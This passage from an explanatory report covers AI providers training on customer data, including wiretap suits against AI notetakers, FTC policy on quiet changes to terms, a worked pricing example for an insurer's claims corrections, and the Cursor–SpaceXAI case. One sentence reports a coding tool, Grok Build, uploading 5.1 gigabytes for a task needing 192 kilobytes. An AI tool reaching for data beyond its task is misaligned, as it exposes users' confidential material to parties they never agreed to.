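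| Fireflies.ai | Created voiceprints without consent | Pending in Illinois, with another suit in California, as of August 2026 |
| SoundHound | Answered restaurant calls and kept them to improve its models | Filed in a California state court in July 2026; no ruling reported by late October |
| Google Gemini | Analysed Gmail, Chat and Meet by default | Dismissed in July 2026 for lack of concrete harm; plaintiffs have amended |

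The Otter.ai ruling is the most important so far. Otter argued that it only served the person who had switched on its notetaker. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the judge let the eavesdropping claim proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter had kept the conversations and used them to develop its own models. Because that reasoning relies on actual use, a vendor that trains on conversations is at risk even if the court rejects the capability test. Otter can still win if the evidence contradicts the allegations.

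In the Granola case, the plaintiff never used the product or accepted its terms. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) reports that Granola trains on anonymized data from its free and business plans unless each user turns this off. The other people in the meeting have no such setting. Their federal claim may still fail because the Granola user's consent is normally enough under federal law.

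A notice that says only that calls are recorded may not protect a vendor that also trains on them. The SoundHound plaintiff was told that the call "will be recorded", but not that an AI company would receive and use it. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) also reports that the complaint quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company uses calls for its own purposes. An insurer that wants an AI assistant on its phone line should tell callers at the start what the vendor does and whether it trains on calls, or choose a vendor that doesn't train on them.

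### Broken promises and quiet changes of terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a January 2024 post, its staff warned companies that offer AI models to other businesses that they must keep their promises about customers' data, including promises not to train on it. In a February post, the staff said that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and discloses this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

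Neither post is binding, and both date from a previous administration. In 2025 the FTC removed many posts of that period from its website, including some about AI. But the principle is much older. In 2004, under a Republican chairman, the agency brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' details, then changed its policy and rented out details it had already collected. In 2023 the FTC made a similar complaint against a genetic testing company, 1Health. Both cases ended in settlements, which bind only the companies involved. But the statute behind them hasn't changed, so a provider would be unwise to treat the removal of the posts as permission.

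Providers are safer if they apply new terms only to new data and ask users clearly before training on older data. A prominent notice is better than changing the terms silently, but it may not be enough for data the provider collected under a promise not to train on it.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) cites a report that the agency wanted documents on privacy policies, safety incidents and safeguards. Such documents would let it compare what the companies promised with what they did. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking a promise about training data.

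Private plaintiffs are testing the same principle. In Khan v. Figma, customers of the design software company allege that it changed its terms and then switched on training on their content by default.

EU law gives users stronger grounds to object. A provider must inform people before it uses their data for a new purpose, so changing the terms without telling them is not enough. Consumer law can also invalidate unfair terms. Pandit and colleagues argue that the AI service terms they read are probably unfair, because they give providers wide freedom and leave users with most of the responsibility. This is their assessment rather than a court ruling, but a consumer who objects to a one-sided change of terms has a plausible argument.

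## Estimating what the right to learn is worth

Suppose the vendor charges the insurer $1.2 million a year for the drafting tool and offers a 15% discount for permission to train its shared model on the handlers' corrections. The discount comes to $180,000 a year, or about 34 cents for each of the 528,000 corrections. Whether that is a good price depends on what the vendor would gain and what the insurer might lose. Nobody can know either figure exactly, but rough estimates are often enough to rule out a bad deal.

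### What the vendor gains

Models usually make fewer errors as their training data grows, but each addition helps less than the one before. In many machine learning tasks, the error rate roughly follows a power law:

error = k · N^(−b)

N is the amount of data, k is a constant, and b determines how fast errors fall as N grows. If b is 0.35, ten times as much data cuts errors by about 55%, since 10^(−0.35) is about 0.45. A customer that adds 1% to the vendor's data cuts errors by about 0.35%, since 1.01^(−0.35) is about 0.9965.

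An exponent of 0.35 is generous. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) calculated exponents between 0.033 and 0.143, with a mean of 0.082, from image-recognition experiments at Google and Facebook. They also cite a range of 0.07 to 0.35 for tasks that include speech recognition and translation. With an exponent of 0.082, ten times the data cuts errors by only 17%, and an extra 1% cuts them by 0.08%.

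These experiments didn't involve corrections to letters, so the vendor should measure its own curve. It can train one model on half of its existing corrections and another on all of them, then test both on letters kept out of training. If the error rate falls from 10% to 9%, b is log(10/9) / log 2, or about 0.15.

Suppose the vendor has 100 customers of this insurer's size and expects $2 million more profit a year if it cuts errors by a tenth. The insurer's 1% of the data is then worth about $70,000 a year with b at 0.35 and $16,000 with b at 0.082, both well below $180,000.

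The calculation assumes that the insurer's data resembles what the vendor already has. If it doesn't, one customer's data can be worth far more. For example, if the vendor holds only 200 corrected letters about subsidence, a specialist insurer with 1,800 more would give it ten times the data on that task, and might more than halve the errors there. Expert corrections can be more valuable still, because even a million corrections from other insurers might not contain the plumber rule.

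Small improvements can also be worth a lot if they make a new use possible. The economists Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of driver-assistance systems, which might reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of data but need far more to reach 99.99%. The last few percentage points are worth the most because they make the system safe enough to use widely. Similarly, an insurer might have handlers check every letter until errors are so rare that the tool can send routine letters unchecked.

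The vendor can also get corrections elsewhere. If it hires experienced claims handlers at $40 an hour and each corrects 20 letters an hour, a correction costs $2. Buying 528,000 of them would cost over $1 million, but because the curve flattens, the vendor might need only 50,000, for $100,000.

An offer of $180,000 is therefore a little suspicious. Perhaps the vendor expects to learn something that hired experts can't teach it, which may be what the insurer wants to protect. Or perhaps the vendor would have given the 15% discount anyway to win the contract. The insurer can find out by asking for two quotes, one with the permission and one without.

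### What the insurer stands to lose

The insurer first needs to estimate what its edge in claims handling is worth. If its practices save it $2.5 million a year compared with its rivals, and the rivals would need two years to work them out for themselves, losing the edge now would cost $5 million. The deal breaks even when

chance of loss × $5,000,000 = $180,000

which gives a chance of 3.6%. Only the extra risk from the permission counts, since rivals might also learn the practices by hiring the insurer's staff.

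The discounts total $540,000 over a three-year contract, so the insurer breaks even at a 10.8% chance of loss. That chance should include losses after the contract ends, because the vendor can keep selling the model it trained.

The insurer may also get a better tool. If training reduces the drafts that handlers edit from 2,400 to 2,200 a day, and each edit takes two minutes at $40 an hour, the insurer saves about $59,000 a year. The table shows how much this saving changes the one-year result.

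| Loss if rivals catch up | Break-even chance, discount only | Break-even chance, discount and better tool |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 18% | 24% |
| $5 million | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| $20 million | 0.9% | 1.2% |

The estimate of the loss affects the answer much more than the better tool does, so the insurer should spend most of its effort on that estimate.

The benefit from a better tool is also easy to overstate. If the other 99 customers allow training, the shared model will improve whether or not this insurer joins them. Adding the insurer's 1% of the data would cut errors by 0.35% and save its handlers about eight edits a day, worth roughly $2,500 a year. The insurer should count the full $59,000 only if it would lose that benefit by refusing, for instance because the vendor reserves the improved model for customers who share.

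Much of the benefit might instead come from the tool learning the insurer's own habits, which a private copy could do without helping rivals. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, a June 2026 note by the law firm Venable, reports that many enterprise providers offer a private version, sometimes at a premium. A customer who chooses one may miss improvements to the shared model. On these figures, a private copy that saved $59,000 of handlers' time would be worth a premium of up to that amount.

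The insurer should also subtract the cost of granting permission, including notifying policyholders and keeping injury claims out of the training set. It can reduce the risk by sharing selectively. Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations When Allowing a Vendor to Train Its AI Models* suggests asking whether the vendor could limit training to specific datasets. For example, corrections of tone and layout reveal little about when the insurer pays claims, and the vendor may still offer a smaller discount for them.

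If the corrections are worth $70,000 to the vendor and the insurer has $5 million at stake, then, ignoring any benefit from a better tool, a price can suit both sides only if the chance of loss is below 1.4%. Above that, the insurer would want more for the permission than the vendor should be willing to pay.

### Learning within and across customers

The vendor's gain also depends on whether one customer's data improves the product for others. In an earlier paper, Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete on price in every period. A customer values a firm's product at

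s + f(min{N, M})

Here s is the value of the product without learning, N is the number of customers the firm has learned from, and M is the point beyond which more data no longer helps. The function f gives the extra value that customers get from that learning.

Across-user learning uses each customer's data to improve the product for everyone, as Google Maps uses drivers' movements to improve its traffic predictions. A firm that wins the market in one period keeps winning, because its product keeps getting better. Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits. Customers become more reluctant to leave, because a rival's product would have to learn about them from scratch, but the firm gains no advantage in attracting new ones.

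All else equal, the winning firm earns more from across-user learning than from within-user learning. This helps explain why a vendor might pay an insurer for permission to train a shared model but charge extra for a private copy. Corrections in the shared model help the vendor win other insurers, while those in a private copy only help it keep that insurer.

Firms in the model sometimes sell below cost to attract customers, because the data will make their product more valuable later. The insurer's discount is a subsidy of this kind. A firm with less data can still win if it has more left to learn, since each new customer is worth more to it. A young vendor may therefore offer more for the same corrections than a market leader whose product now improves little with more data.

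The resulting advantage may not last. Hagiu and Wright point out that rivals can copy an improvement they can see, and that some products learn all they need from a modest amount of data. They think this helps explain why Nest, which made the first smart thermostat, now faces strong competition.

### Evidence from search engines

A data feedback loop exists if more users bring more data, more data makes a better product, and the better product attracts more users. The loop is weak if either of the last two effects is weak. The best evidence on both effects comes from web search, where companies have recorded queries and clicks for many years.

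*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested the two links separately. To find out whether data improves results, the researchers took 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and followed them for a year. They measured how often people clicked the top result as Bing gathered more searches for the same term. Interest in a topic can also change over time, so they counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result.

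Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click rate by about the same amount. Access to Google's much larger body of data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to an estimated 24.8%. The first searches for a term help much more. Going from one search to 5,000 adds about 6.1 percentage points.

A field experiment with 2,354 US desktop users tested whether better results attract users. For some of the Google users who were paid to try Bing, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. This lowered Bing's market share by 3.4 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from no effect to a 9-point fall. Experience with Bing had a clearer effect. A third of the Google users who were paid $10 to switch for two weeks chose to stay with Bing afterwards.

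Allcott and colleagues then simulated a rule forcing Google to share its search and click data with Bing. Google's simulated share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9%, and the average user gained about one cent a year. They call this simulation speculative because it depends on strong assumptions and on data from new search terms only. Microsoft supplied the logs, and one of the economists has done litigation consulting for Google.

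Other evidence points to limited gains from data. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Chiou and Tucker that found little effect on accuracy when search engines kept their logs for a shorter time. They also cite research on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved with more weeks of data about a product but hardly improved with more products in the category. This resembles the difference between learning within and across customers.

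Still, more than 38.7% of searches on Bing were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. Even a large search engine has little data on such terms, and AI providers may likewise have little data on specialist work such as subsidence claims.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI models

In some ways, user data should be less valuable to AI companies than to search engines. A language model has learned from a huge body of text before anyone uses it, and its developer can improve it further with simulated tasks or answers from a stronger model. Complaints in a chat are also harder to interpret than clicks on links.

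But a model can apply a lesson from one letter to very different letters, while a search engine learns mostly about the term that someone typed. Business customers may also respond more strongly to quality than search users do. Bing's users lost a few seconds when the best result was at the bottom of the page, whereas an insurer that pays $1.2 million a year for a service and sends wrong refusals has much more reason to change vendors.

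There is little direct evidence on generative AI. Charles River Associates' *Contested Ground* (2025) concludes that the strong feedback loops of search and social media "seem to be largely absent" so far, and that businesses often use several providers at once. The firm's *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) finds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together hold over 91% of the chatbot market and have all succeeded with different strategies. Claude has a small user base but earns far more per user than its larger rivals. This makes it unlikely that success depends only on having the most users, but market shares don't measure how much any company learned from its users.

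The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that new companies can get the data they need from open sources and commercial data markets. This argument is more convincing for general text than for corrections by claims handlers, which hardly anyone sells. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues instead that the largest technology firms gain their advantage by combining data from many markets and stages of AI development, so a study of any one product could miss it. If she is right, the search evidence would understate what usage data is worth to a company that also owns an office suite and a cloud service.

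Some of the gain may go to the vendor rather than the model developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a "data flywheel effect" in which a company that builds on another's model uses feedback to improve its own tests, settings and adaptations for that model family. The drafting tool's vendor could learn a lot from the handlers even if the developer never saw their edits. The vendor would also depend more on the developer, because some of what it learned would be of little use with another model.

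The loop can also make data worse. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models an economy in which greater use of AI increases the share of future training data that comes from AI, which lowers the data's quality and eventually the models' productivity. If this is right, letters that handlers rewrite should become more valuable relative to the 9,600 drafts a day that go out unchanged, because those contain only the model's words.

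Returns from more data probably diminish quickly for general skills, where providers already have plenty, and more slowly for specialist tasks. None of this work measures how much a given number of business corrections improves a language model. Cursor's live tests come closest, but they covered only one company's users. A vendor that says customers' data is essential should be able to show how much its own model improves as it learns from more of that data.

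### Who should own data that many can use

Economists call data a nonrival good because many insurers, for example, can use the same corrections at once. Withholding data can therefore deny others its benefits, though sharing it would cost almost nothing.

Jones and Tonetti modeled an economy in which every purchase produces data and firms can learn from each other's data as well as their own. Sharing makes firms more productive, but it reduces consumers' privacy and makes it easier for a rival to replace the firm that shares. Jones and Tonetti compared several rules with what an ideal planner would choose. The planner cares only about people's welfare, including their privacy.

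| Who controls the data | Share of data that other firms may use | Welfare compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | Over 99% |
| Firms | 13% | 93% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 40% |

Firms keep data to themselves because they fear being replaced. Consumers don't have this fear, so they sell their data to many firms and withhold it only to protect their privacy.

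The order of these results is more reliable than the numbers. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers examples and warn against comparing them with the real US economy. The numbers depend partly on what they call a casual guess, that data accounts for at most about 5% of GDP, and on the assumption that every firm's data is equally useful to the others. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is Data Nonrivalrous?* objects that Tesla might build its systems so differently that data from Uber and Waymo would be useless to it. A ban on sales would then do much less harm than the 40% figure implies.

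The insurer also doesn't fit the role of the consumer. It competes with the companies that would benefit from its corrections, so if it owned them it would have the same reason to hoard them as the firms in the model. The model's result gives some support to ownership by individual users but only weak support to ownership by business customers. An insurer that keeps the plumber rule secret may cause thousands of other policyholders to have claims wrongly refused. But it might never have paid for the disputes that taught it the rule if it had expected to share it. The model leaves out this incentive because its data is a free by-product of consumption.

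### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues propose that companies pay people for the data they create. They argue that treating data as free ignores users' part in producing it, gives them little reason to produce better data, and leaves most of the gains with a few dominant companies. They suggest that competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" could give users more power. In an article for Brookings, they add that such payments might provide income and a source of meaning as machines take over other work.

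The learning curve shows why the income would probably be small. If a chatbot had 100 million equally active users, and its provider would gain $100 million a year by cutting errors by a tenth, one user's data would be worth about $3.50 a year with b at 0.35.

Supporters can reply that this figure measures only what the provider loses if one person leaves. If half the users withheld their data, errors would rise by about 27%, which at the same rate is worth about $5.50 per participant. If 99% did so, errors would rise fivefold, which is worth about $40 per participant. A union of users would therefore be strong only if nearly everyone joined. It would also have to keep its members from leaving, and the provider would still have the models it had already trained.

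Owners of large data collections already bargain this way. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites news reports that Google signed a $60 million deal for data from the discussion site Reddit, and that Reddit had made $203 million from licensing. Reddit could negotiate because it controlled millions of people's posts.

Another objection is that typing into a chatbot doesn't feel like work. People do it for their own purposes and with little effort, so it is a poor substitute for a lost job. But a single user facing a large provider has about as little bargaining power as a single worker facing a large employer. That is a good reason to let users bargain together, whether or not their data counts as labour.

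The corrections are work for the handlers, and the insurer already pays them for it. A payment of 34 cents per correction would go to the insurer, as the discount does. Handlers who wanted a share would have to negotiate with their employer.

### Why free tiers usually train and business tiers usually don't

A free user costs the provider money and pays no subscription fee. The provider may hope to sell them a paid plan or show them advertising, but it can learn from their conversations straight away. Most individuals have no trade secrets to lose, or don't think about the risk, so a provider can usually get their data at very little cost.

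In its price list for developers, Google says it uses content from the free tier of the Gemini API to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. The paid tier also offers higher limits and more advanced models, so the difference in price isn't purely a charge for privacy.

For a business, the saving from using a free tier is tiny compared with the risk. Suppose each of the insurer's 12,000 daily drafts needs 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. At the current price of Gemini 3.8 Flash, $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, the drafts would cost $45 a day, or $9,900 a year. Even if the free tier allowed that much use, the insurer would be risking a $5 million advantage to save $9,900, and would break even at a 0.2% chance of losing that advantage. Google plans to double these prices in January 2027, which would raise the break-even chance to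 only 0.4%.

Business customers also have lawyers, offers from rival providers, and duties to their own customers. A provider that trained on their data by default would lose some of these customers and might have to give the rest a discount larger than the data was worth. Promising not to train and charging full price is usually more profitable.

Some providers still buy data from businesses. OpenAI began giving free tokens to organizations that shared their API inputs and outputs in December 2024, according to its *Good News! Extended*. It planned to end the programme in April 2025 but later extended it. Eligible organizations can now get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and up to 10 million on smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Those that share their evaluation data can get up to seven free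 evaluation runs a week.

The insurer's drafts for just over a quarter of one day's letters would use up the whole allowance. OpenAI also tells participants not to share sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which rules out claims letters. The programme therefore sets a price for ordinary data but is little help in pricing expert corrections.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default, and that OpenAI and Anthropic do so even on paid personal plans. These subscribers can't negotiate, and few would cancel over a setting they can turn off for free. Since few people change the default, a provider can get most of its subscribers' data without giving them a discount.

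## When the provider competes with its customers

The insurer's break-even estimate assumed that the danger came from other insurers using the same tool. The vendor, the model developer, or any company that buys either of them can also become a rival.

Usage data can hurt a customer by three routes:

- The provider trains a better model and sells it to the customer's rivals, which is how the plumber rule would reach other insurers.
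- The provider sees which uses sell and launches its own product. Suppose the insurer begins to handle claims for smaller insurers and does the work in the vendor's tool. The vendor's telemetry shows the number of letters tripling in six months, so it offers the smaller insurers the same service at a lower price.
- The data gets a new owner. A group that already owns an insurer buys the vendor, and the corrections come with it.

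A ban on training blocks only the first route. In the second example, the vendor could have learned enough from its own invoices, and in the third, the new owner can read the corrections.

The vendor is also exposed, because it is a customer of the model developer. The developer can see how many tokens the claims tool uses, and perhaps the standing instructions that the vendor spent years refining. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has been both a provider and a customer.

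### How Cursor's data came to train Grok

Cursor built its business on other companies' models, mainly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In 2025 both suppliers launched their own coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. No public evidence shows that either company used Cursor's traffic to design its tool. Cursor's rapid growth was in the news, so a supplier could have seen the demand without looking at any logs. The second route is generally hard to detect, because a provider's product can look the same whether the provider copied the idea from private records or from news reports.

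Cursor then reduced its dependence on its suppliers by training its own models, partly on how users responded to them. A setting called Privacy Mode determined whether it could use a user's records for this. Under the June 2026 version of Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, if the setting was on, neither Cursor nor the model providers would train on customer data, and the providers would not store it, except possibly to investigate abuse. If it was off, Cursor could store code, prompts and editor actions and use them to "train our models".

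Cursor had made a broader promise in its listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace chat service. In February 2026 the listing said that, with Privacy Mode off, Cursor might store limited usage and code data to improve its product, but "never for third-party training".

In April, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models, to speed up its model training. On 15 July it edited its data page. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to terms, compared the two versions and found that Cursor had added SpaceXAI to the model providers whose retention policies users should read. Cursor had also deleted a sentence about sharing prompts and telemetry with model providers, along with a footnote promising not to share this data for accounts created before 15 October 2025. Either Cursor had stopped sharing the data, which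 would make both passages obsolete, or users with older accounts had lost the protection the footnote promised.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August. The company disclosed in a footnote to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that the model had received "supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" to make it better at coding and at working as an agent. Cursor's announcement the same day, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, describes training on model-generated data, engineering data and simulated tasks, but doesn't mention the workflow data.

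Two days later, on 14 August, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor (2026) described the purchase as the end of a process that began with the April partnership.

According to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, the company collected the training data no later than June. The workflow data therefore dates from when Cursor was still independent, and it had already improved SpaceXAI's model before the sale closed. A customer who waited for news of a change of ownership before turning on Privacy Mode would have been too late.

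A user who had left Privacy Mode off could argue that Cursor broke its February promise, because SpaceXAI was a third party until 14 August. Cursor could answer that it helped develop Grok 4.6, so the model was partly its own, or that the promise didn't cover anonymized records. It could also say that a listing in another company's app directory isn't part of its contract with users. That last answer would probably carry less weight with the FTC, which can act on a misleading statement wherever a company makes it.

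It is hard to say how much the data improved SpaceXAI's model. On CursorBench, a set of tasks modelled on real work in Cursor, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9%, compared with 66.7% for Grok 4.5 at the same level of effort. But the new model also had a longer training run and better synthetic data, and SpaceXAI did not separate the effects of these changes from those of the workflow data. Whatever the workflow data contributed is now available to anyone who pays for Grok 4.6, including companies that compete with Cursor's users.

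### What is not known about the Cursor data

Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August, raised a separate concern because Cursor was developing it while the acquisition was still in progress. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor engineers had discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the launch. The fact that staff investigated does not show that confidential data reached SpaceX or that anyone trained on it.

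SpaceXAI's two documents about Grok 4.6 don't identify the accounts that the workflow data came from. The part of the training summary about user data describes only interactions with Grok. Business accounts may have been largely excluded, because in 2025 Cursor turned Privacy Mode on by default for team members. But a team's administrator could presumably turn it off, and a small company whose programmers bought individual plans would not have had the team default.

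"Workflow data" is also vague. It could mean whole coding sessions with prompts and source code, or only the order in which programmers opened files, ran tests and accepted edits. The second would reveal much less about a customer's product. It is unclear whether SpaceXAI received the records or Cursor kept them on its own systems and did that part of the training itself.

A security breach that Cursor disclosed in October raises some doubt about how clean such records are. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says an attacker copied records of coding sessions that Cursor had shared with Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for it. Most of the records dated from 2025, all came from sessions outside Privacy Mode, and Cursor was keeping them for analysis and training. A small number still contained passwords or access keys. These may not be the records that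 SpaceXAI used, and Cursor says that fewer than 0.05% of the users without Privacy Mode had records exposed. Still, a filter that misses access keys may also miss the name of an unreleased product. The stolen data included no prompts or code from Privacy Mode users, which is modest evidence that the setting worked.

A satellite operator whose engineers used Cursor in 2025 with Privacy Mode off would have chosen a small software company with no interest in satellites. A year later, the engineers' sessions would have belonged to the owner of Starlink, without the operator signing anything new.

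Cursor kept changing after the sale. On the day the sale closed, ConductAtlas detected that Cursor's terms now sent disputes to Texas courts instead of arbitration. Three days later Cursor launched Origin, which hosts customers' code. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Origin was on by default for paid plans and that Cursor had published no data terms for it. The new owner's record also gave customers reason to worry. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a July test in which SpaceXAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

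OpenAI had a better exit option than most of Cursor's customers because its contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, said the company would use this right and proposed cutting off its models on 12 November because it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms. OpenAI later reversed the decision. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports a new agreement, announced on 2 December, that keeps OpenAI's models in the product. The right to cancel probably strengthened OpenAI's position in negotiating that agreement. Programmers could cancel their subscriptions but had no comparable way to affect what SpaceX did with older records.

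### When a provider copies a customer's business

European regulators have dealt with the second route before, in a case about Amazon, which runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there itself. In 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's retail business was using sellers' private data, such as orders, revenues and visits to their offers, to decide what to sell and at what price. If so, a seller could spend a year finding out which garden lamp people wanted, and Amazon could then use that seller's sales figures to decide to stock the same lamp.

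Amazon disagreed, but in December 2022 it gave binding commitments to end the case. It promised that for five years it would not use non-public data from independent sellers' activities in its own retail business. The promise covers employees and automated tools, and applies to aggregated data as well as data about one seller. An independent trustee monitors it, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. The case is a useful model for a remedy, but it is a weak precedent on liability because the Commission never made a final finding that Amazon had broken the law.

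Amazon had an internal rule against using data about individual sellers. In April 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that employees had found ways around it, for example by looking at detailed sales figures for a car-trunk organizer before Amazon launched a similar one. This is probably the best argument for outside monitoring.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) turned the idea into a general rule for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission designates. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on the designated service. The ban covers aggregated data and anything the gatekeeper can infer from clicks, searches, views and voice data. It has no exception for business users who consent, so a gatekeeper can't avoid the ban with a clause in its standard terms.

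If a model developer were a gatekeeper for its API, this rule would give the claims vendor strong protection. The developer could use the vendor's traffic to run the service and fix faults, but could not study it to design a rival claims tool. Training is a harder case, and no court has settled it. A developer that trained on the vendor's prompts and then sold a claims tool built on the resulting model would arguably be using the data to compete, even if none of its employees had read a prompt.

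For AI customers, the rule's main weakness is its limited coverage. The Act lists ten types of service, including search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but has no separate category for generative AI. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated any chatbot, model API or cloud service. An AI feature inside a designated service, such as the summaries in Google Search, is probably covered. A standalone chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant or a search engine, and a model API as a cloud service.

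Size is another obstacle. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The largest chatbots could reach those figures, but a tool for claims handlers or programmers is unlikely to. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short if it investigates first. In November 2025 it opened such investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which host many of the models that vendors use. If either were designated, a vendor running its model there could object to the host using the vendor's private data to launch a competing product.

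Companies that are not gatekeepers must still obey the EU's older ban on abusing a dominant position, which was the basis of the Amazon case. But the vendor would first have to show that the developer was dominant, which is difficult while several developers sell models of similar quality.

The US has no equivalent of Article 6(2). The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill that a Senate committee approved in January 2022, would have created one for the largest platforms, but it never became law. That leaves section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization. A plaintiff must prove that the provider has monopoly power, which usually means well over half of a market, and that it gained or kept this power by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. A provider that learns from usage data and launches a good product can argue that this is legitimate competition.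 US law also rarely forces a company to supply its competitors, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Verizon v. Trinko (2004).

FTC staff have examined three partnerships between cloud companies and model developers, including who can see what information: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. They used the agency's power to demand internal documents from all five companies and published a report in January 2025. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to a share of revenue or profits, varying degrees of control or consultation, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud.

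The report also found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies, which sell their own models too, sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't get. Data about the insurer's use could therefore be valuable to a cloud company that hosts and partly owns the developer supplying the insurer's vendor. The staff presented this as an area to watch and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They focused more on the developers' information than on that of the developers' customers. The insurer can use the report to prepare questions for a vendor, but the report gives it no new right.

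### When the data gets a new owner

Merger review is the one route by which the law can act before the harm occurs, because competition authorities examine large mergers before they close. The US agencies' 2023 Merger Guidelines recognize that a deal can harm competition by letting the merged company see its rivals' sensitive information. A rival may invest less in new plans if it knows the merged company can see them.

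In 2022, the US Justice Department tried this argument against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, which wanted to buy Change Healthcare. Change carried claims between doctors and insurers, including UnitedHealth's competitors. The department argued that UnitedHealth would mine its rivals' claims data to copy their policies and innovations. The insurer in the example would have a similar fear if a competitor bought its vendor.

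The government lost its challenge to the merger. The judge found it unlikely that UnitedHealth would misuse the data, citing its internal firewalls, its contracts with customers and its financial interest in keeping their trust. The decision shows that a plausible fear about data isn't enough to block a merger in court. It also suggests that strict existing customer contracts may make a merger easier to defend, because the buyer can cite them as a safeguard.

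An authority can also approve a deal with conditions. When Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, the European Commission required it to keep European users' health data separate from its advertising business for ten years. A similar condition on the Cursor deal might have kept older coding sessions out of Grok, but it would have come too late for Grok 4.6, which was trained under a partnership before the sale. Merger law restricts what competitors may exchange before a deal closes, but two companies can have a legitimate reason to train a model together whether or not one later buys the other.

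Merger review was unlikely to solve the Cursor problem, because authorities assess whether a deal reduces competition, and SpaceX was a small seller of coding tools in a market with strong rivals. A deal that does not reduce competition can still give a satellite operator's code to its main competitor.

Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows the danger of relying on what the buyer says at the time. In 2014 Facebook told the European Commission that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later WhatsApp changed its terms to allow such matching. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information but let the merger stand.

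Promises to users can help more, because a sale doesn't cancel them. The FTC reminded Facebook and WhatsApp of this in 2014. In March 2025, when the bankrupt genetic testing company 23andMe was looking for a buyer, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote that any buyer should agree to be bound by the company's privacy policies. In the EU, a new owner also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for any new use of personal data. On this view, SpaceX must honour what Cursor promised to Privacy Mode users in 2025. Those who left the setting off have less to enforce, because they had already allowed Cursor to train on their records.

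### When the law opens data to rivals

Competition law does least to stop the first route, in which a better model helps a customer's rivals. Regulators usually welcome the spread of useful knowledge and sometimes require it.

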